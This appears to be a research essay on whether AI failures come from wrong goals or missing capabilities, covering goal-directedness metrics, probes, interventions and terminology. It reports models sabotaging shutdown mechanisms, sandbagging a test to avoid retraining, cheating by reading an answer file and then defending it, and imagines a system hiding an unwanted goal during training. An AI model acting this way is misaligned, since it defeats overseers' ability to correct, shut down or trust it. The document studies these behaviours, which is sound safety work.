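Xu and Rivera wanted to measure whether a system is goal-directed at all. They call a policy goal-directed to the extent that it is more likely to turn up when one picks a random reward function and finds a near-optimal policy for it than when one picks a policy at random. Counting all possible reward functions is impractical, so they train a classifier on examples of both kinds. If the two kinds are equally common and the classifier gives probability *p* that a policy came from a reward function, the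 measure is

*G* = *p* / (1 − *p*).

A policy with *p* = 0.9 therefore scores 9. A stricter version uses *sparse* reward functions, which reward only a few situations, because doing well on them usually requires looking further ahead.

To apply this idea to language models, Xu and Rivera fine-tuned copies of Meta's LLaMA-2-7B on school mathematics problems. Some copies learned from every token (a word or part of a word) in the text, and others from only one random token in each sequence, to resemble a sparse reward. A classifier trained on the activations of these copies correctly ranked models fine-tuned on a different set of problems, placing those trained on one token as the most sparse, followed by those trained on ten tokens and then those trained on all tokens.

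The result shows that a style of training leaves a detectable trace, but not that the trace is a goal, and the classifier was not designed to identify which goal a model has. Treating the trace as evidence of a goal depends on the assumption that sparse training makes a system goal-directed. Xu and Rivera admit that it is hard to establish the correct answer for any test case, and one of their checks failed. They took policies for a game in which a taxi delivers passengers and altered 70 to 80 actions in each, so that the taxi got stuck in loops. A related classifier, which read the policies directly, rated the altered policies roughly the same as the originals.

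Arghal and colleagues came closer to addressing which part failed. They asked GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, to move through grids written out as text, with the whole map in view. They trained a probe to label each square as the agent, the goal, a wall, open space or padding, based on the model's activations and the square's coordinates. From these labels they reconstructed the map that the model seemed to be using. The probe labelled about 70% of the squares correctly, and it often marked several squares around the true goal as the goal.

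They then compared the model's moves with the best moves on its reconstructed map. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were optimal on the reconstructed one. Arghal and colleagues conclude that a substantial share of the failures came from an inaccurate picture of the grid, not from a lack of direction towards the goal. In this report's terms, those would be capability failures.

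This is the kind of classification that the inner-workings view is meant to make possible, but the evidence for it is only moderate. When a goal lies diagonally across open ground, two of the four possible moves are optimal, so if a map puts the goal in slightly the wrong place, some wrong moves will look optimal by chance. The model's moves also matched the real grid somewhat more often than the reconstructed one. Arghal and colleagues suggest this is because they had to choose a single square for the goal from a blurred area, and allowing several candidate squares improved the match.

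The model also may not use the information that the probe reads. When Arghal and colleagues replaced activations with ones from a grid where the agent or the goal had moved, the model's choices changed only if they did this in every layer at once and at certain points in the text. Changing a single layer at the points where they had tested their probes had no effect. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban (2024)* likewise combines probes with deliberate changes to the activations, because a pattern that a probe can read may not affect what the model does.

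A network can represent a goal that is not its own. *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2025) reports probes on a network that had learned to predict the behaviour of agents pursuing a series of subgoals. The data did not include the subgoals, but the probes could identify the current one about 50% of the time from the middle of the network onwards, up from 30% in earlier layers. A network that predicts the agents' behaviour may keep track of the subgoals that explain it without pursuing them itself.

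### Whether a probe presupposes the answer

A probe can only identify what its labels cover. Arghal and colleagues could label the goal for their probe because their instructions to the model named a goal square. In separate tests, they put a key in the grid with no door for it to open. The model still picked up the key in 17% of its attempts, and 75% of its wrong moves took it towards the key. They suggest that the model had learned from games to associate keys with progress, and that this association competed with the instructions. One could call that a second goal or a distraction. A probe whose only label for a goal is the square named in the instructions could not show which description is right.

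Even a successful probe may be slightly mislabeled. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) looked for plans in a game-playing agent and found little sign of the concept that had worked in the puzzle game Sokoban. Limiting the concept to the next 16 steps improved the scores, but they remained fairly low. The paper suggests that the label may only correlate with the concept the agent actually uses to plan.

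Rajcic and Søgaard make this a general objection. They argue that different systems, or even different parts of one system, can pursue the same goal by entirely different means, so the goal may have no common inner sign. They add that some systems may not store the goal at all, citing experiments in which mice seemed to track their progress through a task rather than represent its end point. They also argue that a goal depends partly on the outside world, since a mouse may be searching for cheese while aware only of searching for something yellow.

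Their own experiment adds little to this case. They trained up to 1,000 small linear networks, each on one of two artificial tasks, and then trained classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance. But weights are the fixed settings that training produces, and very different weights can produce the same behaviour, so the result leaves open whether the task could be read from the activations.

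A better reply to the objection is that nobody has to trust a single probe, because an account at one level restricts what can be true at the others. This helped in research on how neural networks learn modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock. Researchers had disagreed because different networks seemed to contain different circuits. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) found one abstract procedure that all of them carried out, so networks that work differently at a lower level can still share a description at a higher one.

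The CoinRun evidence can be used in the same way. If the agent were heading for the wall, the actor should have stopped there, but it did not. The critic's estimate also did not rise when a coin was present at the end of a level, though one might expect it to if the network recognized coins in their usual place and failed to recognize them only elsewhere. A defender of the missed-coin reading can reply that the actor may use information that the critic does not, or that the agent assumes a coin is there. But the defender then needs one of these extra claims, and researchers can look for evidence of it.

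Interpretation is still needed under these restrictions. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* observes that without it, one can say only that a trained network's vectors are its representations and its calculation is its algorithm. The boundaries between levels are also partly a matter of choice. Marr (1976) had counted four levels in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, and *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025) notes that neural networks blur the line between algorithm and implementation.

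### Whether one level has priority

Marr himself gave priority to the computational level. He wrote that trying to understand vision by studying only neurons is like trying to understand how birds fly by studying only feathers, whose shape makes sense only once one understands aerodynamics. Starting from the computational level works well for a system that is good at its task, because one can then infer much of what it computes from what the task requires. It is less helpful with the CoinRun agent, which fails where its learned behaviour departs from the intended task.

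Marr also observed, more usefully for understanding failures, that different algorithms tend to fail in radically different ways when they are pushed to their limits or deprived of important information. "Go to the wall" and "keep moving right" produce the same behaviour in every ordinary level and differ only when the wall is permeable. Predicting the next failure therefore requires knowing the agent's procedure, not only what it achieved in training.

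Which part of the procedure matters depends on what one plans to do. If the agent will not learn any more, the actor matters, and its tendency to move right makes "wrong goal" the more useful description. If training will continue, the critic matters too, because its estimates will keep shaping the actor. Repairing the critic might not be enough, though, since Langosco and colleagues point out that an actor could learn the wrong goal even from a critic with the true values. An engineer who wants to edit the network directly needs to know whether it has any feature for coins. If it has none, the engineer would first have to give the agent a way to see them, whatever one calls its goal.

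## The view that experiments on the agent decide

On this view, the right description of a failure is the one that keeps predicting the agent's behavior correctly when someone changes the agent or its surroundings. The method is the *intervention*, which means deliberately changing one factor while holding the others fixed to see what depends on it. For example, an engineer could give the CoinRun agent a way to see coins. If the agent starts leaving its route to collect them, coins were probably its goal all along and it was failing to recognize them. If it runs past coins that it can now see, collecting them was probably never its goal.

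The strongest argument for the view is that people classify a failure to decide what to change. They want to know whether better vision would fix the agent, or whether it would behave well in a level built differently. A description that correctly predicts the effects of such changes needs little further justification. People cannot predict these effects from past behaviour that fits both a wrong goal and a missing capability, and a goal-like pattern inside the network is useful evidence only if changing it changes what the agent does.

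### Interventions and invariance

The philosopher James Woodward developed the general idea in *Making Things Happen* (2003). He argues that explaining an event means showing how it would have been different if its causes had been different. A falling barometer predicts a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand does not cause one. Lowering the air pressure would change both the barometer and the weather, so the pressure, not the barometer, explains the storm.

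For Woodward, an intervention to test whether X affects Y must set X independently of its usual causes. It must affect Y only through X, and it must not coincide with some other cause of Y. If Y changes under these conditions, X is a cause of Y.

He calls a generalization *invariant* if it would still hold under interventions on the things it mentions. Invariance comes in degrees. Hooke's law, which relates a spring's extension to the force on it, holds when someone pulls a little harder but fails when they overstretch the spring. The law still explains the spring's behaviour within those limits.

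"The agent runs to the coin" was true in every training level of CoinRun, but not after Langosco and colleagues moved the coin. "The agent runs right" was still true after that change and after they made the end wall permeable, so it is the better generalization. But it fits both readings of the agent, that it has the wrong goal and that it lacks a capability. To decide between them, the experimenter needs a change after which the agent would behave differently under the two readings.

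### Agents as systems that would adapt

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses interventions to define agents. A system is an agent if it would adapt its policy when its actions influenced the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider. A firm that sets its price to maximize profit does meet the definition, since it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more price-sensitive.

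The main example is a mouse on the middle one of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left with probability 0.1. The squares are icy, so the mouse has a 0.75 probability of ending up on the side it chooses and otherwise slips to the opposite side. Choosing right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and choosing left gets it with probability 0.30. If the experimenters change the ice so that the mouse slips 75% of the time, these two probabilities swap. A mouse that wants the cheese and has had enough trials to learn about the new ice should now choose left.

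So far, the mouse might want the cheese or might like the right-hand square. To find out, the experimenters break the connection between the mouse's position and its chance of getting cheese. If the mouse then stops adapting to changes in the ice, its position mattered only as a means to the cheese. Kenton and colleagues turn this into a general procedure and prove that, under certain assumptions, it correctly identifies which variables are decisions and which are goals.

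This is very close to the question of whether the CoinRun agent runs to the end as a goal in itself or as a way of getting the coin. But the test cannot answer that question for the trained agent, because its policy is frozen after training and cannot adapt when its actions start to have different effects. Kenton and colleagues accept that such a policy is generally not an agent by their definition, but that the training process that produced it is. They treat a thermostat the same way. An existing thermostat would not adapt if someone made its heater cool the room, but its designers would have built it differently if they had known the heater would do that.

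The proof also assumes that every agent chooses the best available policy after every intervention. A mouse that wanted cheese but was slow to learn about the ice would break this assumption, and the procedure might classify it as not wanting cheese. Anyone who uses the test to diagnose a failure therefore has to check separately that the system noticed the change and could respond to it.

### A procedure for the CoinRun agent

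An experimenter can still change what a frozen agent sees. Touching the coin ends the episode, so a coin on the direct route would stop even an agent that had no interest in it. The coin should therefore be on a ledge that the agent can reach only by leaving its route. The two readings then make these predictions:

| Change | Wrong-goal reading | Missed-coin reading | Do they differ? |
|---|---|---|---|
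| Coin alone on a ledge in mid-level | Runs to the end | Runs to the end | No |
| Coin on the ledge beside a copy of the end wall | Runs to the end | Climbs to the coin | Yes |
| Coin alone, but altered so that the agent detects it | Runs to the end | Climbs to the coin | Yes |
| End wall moved to the left of the start, no coin | Goes left if it wants the wall, right if it wants to move right | Goes left or right, depending on where it expects a coin | No |
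| End pays 10 points and coin pays nothing | Runs to the end | Runs to the end | No |
| Agent learns that the end no longer has coins, with its goal unchanged | Runs to the end | Looks elsewhere | Yes |

The test with the copied wall needs a control, because an agent that seeks walls would climb to the ledge with or without a coin. The experimenter should keep the ledge and wall the same and compare how often the agent climbs with the coin and without it. If it climbs much more often when the coin is there, the coin is affecting its behavior, which counts against the simple wrong-goal reading. Someone could still say that the agent's goal is "a coin beside a wall", so this result would not rule out every wrong-goal reading.

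A negative result would be weaker evidence. If the agent ignores a coin that the experimenter has enlarged or brightened, getting coins may not be its goal, or the change may not have helped it recognize them. The third test therefore includes a separate check that the agent detects the coin.

Changing the rewards does not help, because rewards have no effect on a frozen policy. If training continued in ordinary levels, both kinds of agent would earn points for running to the end and would keep doing so.

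The last test is the most direct and resembles Kenton and colleagues' method for distinguishing an agent's means from its goals. But it is hard to carry out on this agent, which can learn that the end is empty only through more training. Because that training would no longer reward running to the end, it would weaken the habit whether the habit came from a goal or a belief. Language models are easier to test this way because an experimenter can tell them what has changed.

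### Measuring abilities first

One way to separate goals from abilities is to measure the abilities in a setting where the goal is unlikely to be in doubt. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, do this by testing a model on the parts of a task before giving it the whole. They define goal-directedness as a model's propensity to use its available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal. If *R* is the model's average score on the whole task, *R*<sub>0</sub> the score from acting at random, and *R*<sub>c</sub> the score it would get by making full use of its measured capabilities, then

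GD = (*R* − *R*<sub>0</sub>) / (*R*<sub>c</sub> − *R*<sub>0</sub>).

A model that scores 1 does as well as its abilities allow, even if it does the task badly. MacDermott and colleagues' MEG, by contrast, gives a lower score to a clumsy mouse than to a skilful one.

The tasks use three, four or five simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. The model can measure a block any number of times, but each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height. In one task, the model has to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. In a separate test, it only has to estimate the height of one block. Everitt and colleagues used the errors from that test in 10,000 simulations to work out how tall the towers would have been if the model had measured equally carefully while building.

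With four blocks, towers made from two picked at random average 15 cm, and towers made from the two tallest average 17 cm. Suppose a model measures well enough to average 16.8 cm, but its towers average only 16.2 cm. Its score is (16.2 − 15) / (16.8 − 15) = 0.67. It falls 0.8 cm short of the best towers, 0.2 cm because its ability to measure is limited and 0.6 cm because it does not fully use that ability.

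Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI in spring 2025, running each model 30 times for every combination of task and number of blocks. In other tasks, the models had to build two towers of nearly equal height, sometimes with random disruptions to their actions and irrelevant text from Wikipedia. Most models did not fully use their abilities. All the models took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each of five blocks once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and started building anyway. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness, and the models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks.

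It is less clear whether the unused ability is a goal failure. The model might also have another goal, and Everitt and colleagues mention that developers may have trained it to keep its answers short. Or it might be bad at managing several subtasks at once, which would be a capability failure that the separate tests did not measure. The researchers partly addressed this by leading the Gemini models through the subtasks one at a time in a single long conversation. The models generally did better this way than on the whole task unaided, so the length of the conversation did not fully explain why they did worse on their own. But being led through the steps also meant they did not have to decide when to move on, so the result does not rule out a weakness in planning.

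Rajcic and Søgaard, who deny that goal-directedness can be measured objectively, accept that this approach could in theory correct for differences in ability. However, it works only for tasks that divide naturally into parts, and it measures only how far a model pursues the goal in its instructions.

### Models that resisted shutdown

The best-known dispute of this kind concerns language models that interfered with their own shutdown. Palisade Research, an AI safety group, gave models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would trigger a shutdown. OpenAI's o3 often sabotaged the shutdown mechanism, sometimes even after being told to allow the shutdown. Gemini 2.5 Pro also sabotaged it, but less often. One possible explanation was that the models had survival as a goal, which would make this a serious goal failure.

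Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda tested another explanation in 2025, that the models had received conflicting instructions and did not know which took priority. Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* reports what happened when they changed the instructions to Gemini 2.5 Pro in a similar environment, with 1,000 attempts in each condition:

| Condition | Immediate compliance |
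|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Advance instruction to comply with shutdown | 84% |
| Instruction that shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| Same, with a warning that a newer model will replace this one | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the task | 100% |

The researchers counted an attempt as compliant only if the model immediately asked for the next problem. Trying to save results or submit answers early counted as non-compliance, so the 7% figure does not mean that the model sabotaged the shutdown in the other 93% of attempts. With the clearer instructions, o3 and o4-mini also complied in all 500 of their attempts each.

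When the shutdown came after the model had submitted its answers, staying on no longer helped with the task, and the resistance disappeared. As with Kenton and colleagues' mouse, the result of breaking the connection between survival and the task suggests that survival mattered only as a means. If the model had wanted to survive for its own sake, it should have resisted then too, unless the desire was weak or the model didn't believe the threat. In its written reasoning, the model often suggested that the shutdown message might be part of a puzzle.

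Palisade had meanwhile published a follow-up study in which clearer instructions reduced the resistance but did not eliminate it. Google DeepMind tried Palisade's wording in its own environment and confirmed that it worked less well. Palisade has replied that it never attributed the behaviour to a general wish to survive, and that much of it seems to come from something like a drive to complete tasks. It found that some models still resisted after being told that shutdown takes precedence.

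The two groups agree more than their dispute might suggest, and their results count against a strong survival drive in these models. The remaining disagreement is about how to describe a model that resists shutdown to finish its work. Google DeepMind attributes the resistance to unclear instructions, which suggests a misunderstanding and therefore a capability failure. A commenter on the post preferred to say that the model had worked out that staying on would help it finish, but that the model did not think this mattered enough to override an explicit order. On that description, the model understood the situation but gave the shutdown too little weight when its instructions were ambiguous, which sounds more like a goal failure. Under both descriptions, the model should comply when the order is clear. The predictions might differ when the model can correctly state the user's priorities but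 has no explicit instruction to follow them.

### What a changed prompt changes

Experiments on language models often change the prompt, and it can be hard to tell what the change does. The prompt that brought Gemini's compliance to 100% also told it to keep asking for the next task, because it had sometimes tried to accept the shutdown by doing nothing. Both additions may therefore have contributed to the last improvement, from 84%. Someone who tries enough prompts can probably remove almost any behaviour, so finding one that works shows little unless it is clear why it worked.

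Under Woodward's conditions, an intervention counts only if it affects the behaviour solely through the factor under test. It is harder to know whether a particular edit meets that standard. In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Aditya and Gerson found that changing the prompt or environment was by far their most effective way to test explanations, but they rarely got an edit right on the first try. They recommend reading the model's reasoning to see how it interpreted the edit, then checking the conclusion with other methods. In *How to Design Environments for Understanding Model Motives*, Gerson and Aditya add that the original set-up should state clearly what the user wants and should not suggest the bad behaviour or offer a reason for it.

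One of their cases resembles the shutdown dispute. They told DeepSeek R1 that it would lose its arithmetic skills and not be deployed if it scored above 50% on an easy test. It stayed at or below that score about 60% of the time, but it often concluded in its reasoning that the user wanted a low score. When they corrected this impression in two different ways, the rate fell to 6.5% and 4.2%. The same approach reduced o3's rate from 31.6% to zero, although Aditya and Gerson are less confident about that model because they could not read its full reasoning.

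Changing one factor at a time can also miss a cause. Aditya and Gerson asked the model Kimi K2.5 to improve an email to investors, and left documents in its files showing that the company's product was helping a government agency in Myanmar to monitor ethnic minorities. The model disclosed this, or otherwise raised the alarm, in 65% of attempts. Removing the ethical content reduced the rate to 35%, and also removing several other possible reasons for raising the alarm reduced it to about 3%. Changing the country to Sweden made no difference on its own, but it reduced the rate from 18% to 13% once they had removed some of the stronger reasons.

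A more fundamental objection is that a single change may alter both what the system believes and what it pursues. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that a prompt meant to make a model lie can instead change what it believes, so that its false answer is honest. In another of Aditya and Gerson's experiments, Kimi K2 Thinking often cheated at a guessing game by reading the file that contained the answer. When they later asked the model about its own conduct, it defended the cheating as legitimate about 80% of the time, but it never did so when they described the same conduct in the third person. To hold the model's beliefs fixed, an experimenter would first have to decide which of these answers expresses them.

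Sometimes a well-chosen change in the situation can help distinguish two explanations of an agent's behaviour. Smith and colleagues imagine a dog that whines at the door as if it needs the toilet, and then plays in the garden. It may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may simply have learned that whining opens the door. If it keeps whining when the owner is obviously sceptical, the second, simpler explanation looks better. This is because the owner's scepticism should matter to a dog that plans to deceive, but has no obvious effect on how much the dog wants to go out. Experimenters can look for a similar change in other cases, though they may not find one.

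### Preferring the shorter description

When no available experiment distinguishes between two descriptions, one can choose the simpler one. *Minimum description length* makes this rule precise by counting the bits needed to write down each description and its exceptions, as in Dennett's example of the striped pictures.

Suppose each claim in a description takes 10 bits to state. Identifying one of 32 test levels as an exception takes 5 bits, since 2<sup>5</sup> = 32. The wrong-goal reading contains one claim, that the agent heads for the end. The missed-coin reading contains three: that the agent wants coins, that it recognizes them only beside walls, and that it otherwise goes where coins used to be.

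| Imagined results | Wrong goal | Missed coin |
|---|---|---|
| Coin alone in all 32 levels, and the agent always runs to the end | 10 bits | 30 bits |
| Coin alone in 24 levels and beside a wall on a ledge in 8, and the agent climbs to 7 of those 8 coins | 10 + 7 × 5 = 45 bits | 30 + 1 × 5 = 35 bits |

In the first case, the extra claims explain nothing, so the wrong-goal reading is shorter. In the second, they remove more bits from the description than they add.

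Kenton and colleagues criticize the use of compression to define agents, which they attribute to Orseau and colleagues. They object that a single choice between two options is already too short for a goal to compress. They also object that the method uses only what a system actually does, so it may mistake an accidental success, like that of the rock in the pipe, for a goal. Adding experimental results to the record, as in the second case above, largely answers this second criticism, because a description of the rock as trying to block the pipe would need an exception each time someone tried a wider pipe.

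The length of a description also depends on the language it is written in. In a language with a single term for "seeks coins as they looked in training", the missed-coin reading might need only 10 bits, and the first case would be a tie. The usual reply is that a translation program of fixed length can convert descriptions from one general-purpose programming language to another. The choice of language can therefore change the difference in length between two descriptions by only a limited amount, and enough results for which they give different predictions will outweigh it.

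That reply does not help when the descriptions agree about every result. Each extra bit in effect halves a description's prior weight, so the 20-bit difference in the first case gives odds of about a million to one in favor of the wrong-goal description. Those odds come entirely from assigning 10 bits to each claim. Ben and Clara, who disagreed about the agent in the corridor, could each choose a language in which their own explanation was shorter.

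## The view that the distinction can be dropped

A fourth view is that Ben and Clara don't need to settle their dispute. Safety researchers need to know that *the system competently and reliably brings about an outcome nobody intended*, which is true whether Ben or Clara is right. This description includes the skill and consistency that make such failures dangerous, without referring to what the system wants or believes.

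Shah and colleagues tested an agent that another team had trained to visit coloured spheres in the right order, which it could learn by following an expert bot. When they replaced the expert with a bot that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent followed that one too and kept losing points, although it could observe the losses. An agent that stood still or moved at random would usually have scored 0 or 1, so the trained agent's skill made the result worse. Its goal may have been to follow its partner, or it may have been to score points while relying on the partner to show the right order, but the loss was the same either way.

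Engineers can also repair a failure without deciding whether the system has the wrong goal or lacks a capability. Suppose a sorting arm in a recycling plant drops glass bottles into the paper bin whenever they have large labels. It may have learned to collect labels, or it may mistake these bottles for cartons. The operators know which bottles the arm missorts and how often. They add pictures of such bottles to the training set, and the arm then sorts a fresh batch correctly. They would have done this under either description, just as training on varied levels repaired the CoinRun agent whether it had the wrong goal or lacked a capability.

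Shah and colleagues suggest another remedy of this kind, in which a system keeps several learned programs that all fit the training data and asks a human when they disagree. If one program would run past the coin and another would climb to it, the system asks, and nobody needs to know why the first would have run past. But a system that acts only when all its programs agree may be too cautious to be useful. If it instead weighs the programs by probability, its behavior depends heavily on the prior weights.

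A neutral statement also covers systems that have no goals in any strong sense, only habits that happen to work well together. *Re-Define Intent Alignment?* (2021), an online post about terminology, suggests that focusing on how systems generalize may have the advantage of relying less on the assumption that the worst catastrophes are intentional.

### How neutral the existing wordings are

Some older vocabulary relied on the distinction. Mikulik (2019), in *2-D Robustness*, proposed two axes for describing how a system copes with new situations, roughly "capabilities" and "alignment". A system that skilfully achieves a different objective has kept its capabilities, unlike one that simply breaks. Mikulik thinks the skilful system is generally more dangerous, because it might hinder people who try to shut it down. More robustness is therefore not always better, and people might prefer a system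 that becomes totally confused to one that stays competent at the wrong thing. Mikulik admits that there was no obvious way to measure the two axes, whereas robustness on a single axis can be measured by the drop in performance.

Other wordings commit their users to less, but all of them keep part of the distinction:

| Wording | What its user has to accept | Does it separate a wrong goal from a missed coin? |
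|---|---|---|
| The neutral sentence above | The outcome is unintended, and the system produces it skilfully and reliably | No |
| "Behavioural objective" (Langosco and colleagues) | The system appears to optimize some other reward | No |
| Behaviour "consistent with a goal" (Shah and colleagues) | The system performs some other task well, and could perform the intended one | Partly, because it excludes agents that are unable to get the coin |
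| Behaviour that competently advances an unintended high-level goal (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann) | The behaviour serves some high-level goal | Not by itself |
| Two axes (Mikulik) | Capabilities and alignment can vary separately | Only if someone can measure the axes |

Every row separates skilful behaviour from a breakdown, so even the neutral sentence does too. It leaves open only what explains the skilful behaviour.

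*Goal Misgeneralization* uses an especially minimal definition of a goal. A system's goals in a given situation are the tasks it performs well there without further tuning, so it can have several at once and need not represent or desire any of them. For example, Shah and colleagues gave the language model Gopher ten sample dialogues in which it had to ask for two unknown values before doing a sum. When they then asked it to evaluate 6 + 2, it asked what 6 was. They describe its goal as asking the user at least one question before answering, which doesn't imply that the model likes asking questions. But their definition of goal misgeneralization also requires the system to be capable of the intended task, so anyone who uses it still has to find out what the system can do.

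Definitions based only on behaviour can also undermine terms that depend on them. Evan Hubinger, who helped develop the two-axis picture, proposed in 2020 that a system has *intent alignment* if perfect pursuit of its behavioural objective would be good for people. *Re-Define Intent Alignment?* objects that the behavioural objective depends on what the system accomplishes. "Intent" then describes the system's impact, for which Hubinger already had a separate term.

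If the behavioural objective has to fit everything a system does, including its mistakes, no system can be bad at pursuing it. A commenter on *2-D Robustness* gives the example of path-planning robots with a reward written by engineers. These robots often do poorly in new surroundings because their search is too weak to find a good path. Anyone who assumed that such a robot planned perfectly would infer a reward from its movements that differs from the one the engineers wrote.

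### Measuring consistency without asking about goals

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, measure failures without looking inside the system. They give a model the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the model's average behaviour is from the right answer, and variance is how much its attempts differ from one another. Suppose one archer's arrows land 3 cm left of the target on average, with a standard deviation of 1 cm. The average squared error is 3² + 1² = 10. Another archer is 1 cm off on average, with a standard deviation of 3 cm, so the total is also 1² + 3² = 10. Averaging the positions of ten arrows divides the variance by ten but does not change the bias. The squared error falls only to 9.1 for the first archer, but to 1.9 for the second.

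Hägele and colleagues found this pattern when they averaged the answers of OpenAI's o4-mini to difficult science questions. The variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of attempts averaged, and the bias did not change. So a neutral measurement can sometimes predict which repair will work, although they note that averaging is impractical when a system's actions are hard to undo. They also found that variance made up a larger share of the error when models reasoned for longer or took more actions, which makes those failures too unreliable to fit the neutral sentence.

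Their interpretation is less neutral than their measurement, because they equate bias with consistent pursuit of the wrong objective. The LessWrong user RobertM (2026), in *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, objects that a lack of ability can cause bias too. In one of the experiments, networks learned to copy a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. The smaller networks eventually could no longer follow the right path and got stuck. This made their error consistent, but it is not evidence that they were aiming for a different point. A reply on behalf of the researchers did not address this example, but conceded that "coherence" was a confusing name for what they had measured.

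Hägele and colleagues also suggest dividing bias into the gap between the system's average behaviour and its training objective, and the gap between that objective and the intended one. This helps show whether the designers should correct the reward. But in CoinRun the reward was already correct, so all of the agent's bias falls in the first gap, whether the failure is read as a wrong goal or as a missed coin.

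### Soares's criticism of "misgeneralization"

Soares (2023), in *Misgeneralization as a misnomer*, argues that the existing vocabulary already groups too many failures together. He imagines two AI systems that tell people jokes and buy them flowers during training. The first cares about making people happy but has the wrong concept of happiness, and once it is powerful it locks everyone in cells and drugs them with opiates. The second had only a mixture of other goals, such as getting energy and memory, which happened to balance in a way that made people happy until it became more capable.

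Soares thinks these failures need different solutions. The designers of the first system have to make its concept of happiness match theirs even in extreme cases, while the designers of the second have to get it to pursue a particular concept at all. He thinks "misgeneralization" is misleading for both, especially the second. Primates that invented condoms had never been pursuing a concept of genetic fitness, so they did not generalize one wrongly.

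Steven Byrnes replied that he uses "generalization" neutrally, to mean that training updates a system in some situations and the system then acts in others. For him, the "mis" adds the programmer's judgement that the system acted wrongly. Another commenter thought "misgeneralization" still suggested a naturally correct way to generalize, and proposed "malgeneralization" instead. A third thought Soares's two systems differed only in degree, since both had acquired a wrong goal.

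One of the researchers behind the CoinRun experiment drew the distinction differently. If the designers reward a system for making people happy and it does so with drugs, it still does well on the training objective, so the reward is at fault. On this account, only the second system misgeneralizes. The researcher also called the definition in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* flawed in many ways, partly because an agent's goal may concern things that the reward function does not cover. However, the researcher knew of no alternative without similarly large flaws.

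Byrnes's usage resolves the complaint about the word, but not the point about solutions. Soares worries that people who group all these failures together will dismiss them as a "skill issue" that smarter systems will not have. He argues that a smarter system will probably understand what people mean by happiness, but that the hard part is getting it to pursue that. A reader cannot tell from the neutral sentence whether greater ability would fix a failure or make it worse.

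### Whether choosing a remedy requires a verdict

This is the main objection to dropping the distinction, and Ngo, Chan and Mindermann state it precisely for systems that plan. One such system, PlaNet, learns separate models to estimate its current situation, predict the results of its actions and predict the reward. It generates many possible action sequences, predicts where each would lead, and uses the predicted rewards to improve its plan.

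Suppose a planner of this kind runs tomato greenhouses. In training, plants with more leaves also bore more fruit. In a new greenhouse, it feeds the plants heavily and gets lush leaves but only 6 kg of tomatoes, where moderate feeding would have produced 10 kg. It may score plans by the amount of fruit but wrongly predict that heavy feeding increases it. Or it may score plans by the amount of leaf. In that case, it would feed the plants even more, except that it expects this to scorch them. Engineers now give it a model that makes better predictions:

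| Faulty part | Result before | Result with better predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions | Heavy feeding, 6 kg | Moderate feeding, 10 kg |
| Scoring | Heavy feeding, 6 kg | Very heavy feeding with extra water, 1 kg |

In the second row, the better model correctly predicts that extra water will prevent scorching, so the planner can grow even more leaves.

A defender of neutral language can reply that the grower still doesn't need to classify the failure. She can try the new model in one greenhouse, count the tomatoes, and keep it only if the yield improves. This is a good answer when a trial is cheap and its conditions resemble those in which the system will be used.

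But suppose the trial greenhouse has no pipes for extra water. A planner that scores leaves will act as before and produce 6 kg. The grower can correctly report that the repair made no difference, but she can't infer from this what will happen in greenhouses that do have pipes. If she knew that the planner scored leaves, she could predict the loss in those greenhouses. She could express that knowledge without the word "goal", but she would still be distinguishing a fault in the scoring from a fault in the predictions.

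The same problem arises with systems that do not exist yet. A commenter on *2-D Robustness* suggests that capability failures may go away as systems get larger, while alignment failures get worse. If so, classifying a failure in today's system as one or the other helps to predict how its successor will fail, before anyone can test it.

Trying a repair can also do lasting damage. Shah and colleagues trained an agent to earn points by chopping trees in a small simulated forest, where trees grew back faster when more of them were left. The agent's score rose at first as it got better at chopping, but then it cut down all the trees in most copies of the forest and earned almost nothing for a long time. Further training eventually taught it to leave trees standing when few remained. Shah and colleagues call the clearing of the forest goal misgeneralization, though one could also call it a failure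 to foresee the consequences. In versions where an empty forest could not grow back, the agent still cut down every tree, and further training could not have restored them.

A trial may even appear to succeed when the repair has failed. Shah and colleagues imagine a very capable system that has an unwanted goal but knows that people may shut it down if it behaves badly. It acts in training exactly like a system with the intended goal, and could do the same in a trial of any repair. They suggest looking inside such a system for signs that it knows its actions are not what people intended. To interpret those signs, researchers would have to separate what the system knows from what it pursues.

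## Whether training behaviour settles which goal the agent had

A system that hides an unwanted goal during training is an extreme case of training behaviour failing to settle which goal a system has. The CoinRun agent hid nothing, but its training behaviour still fits more than one goal, because the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. Saying that the test revealed a learned goal of moving right assumes that the agent already had that goal before anyone moved the coin.

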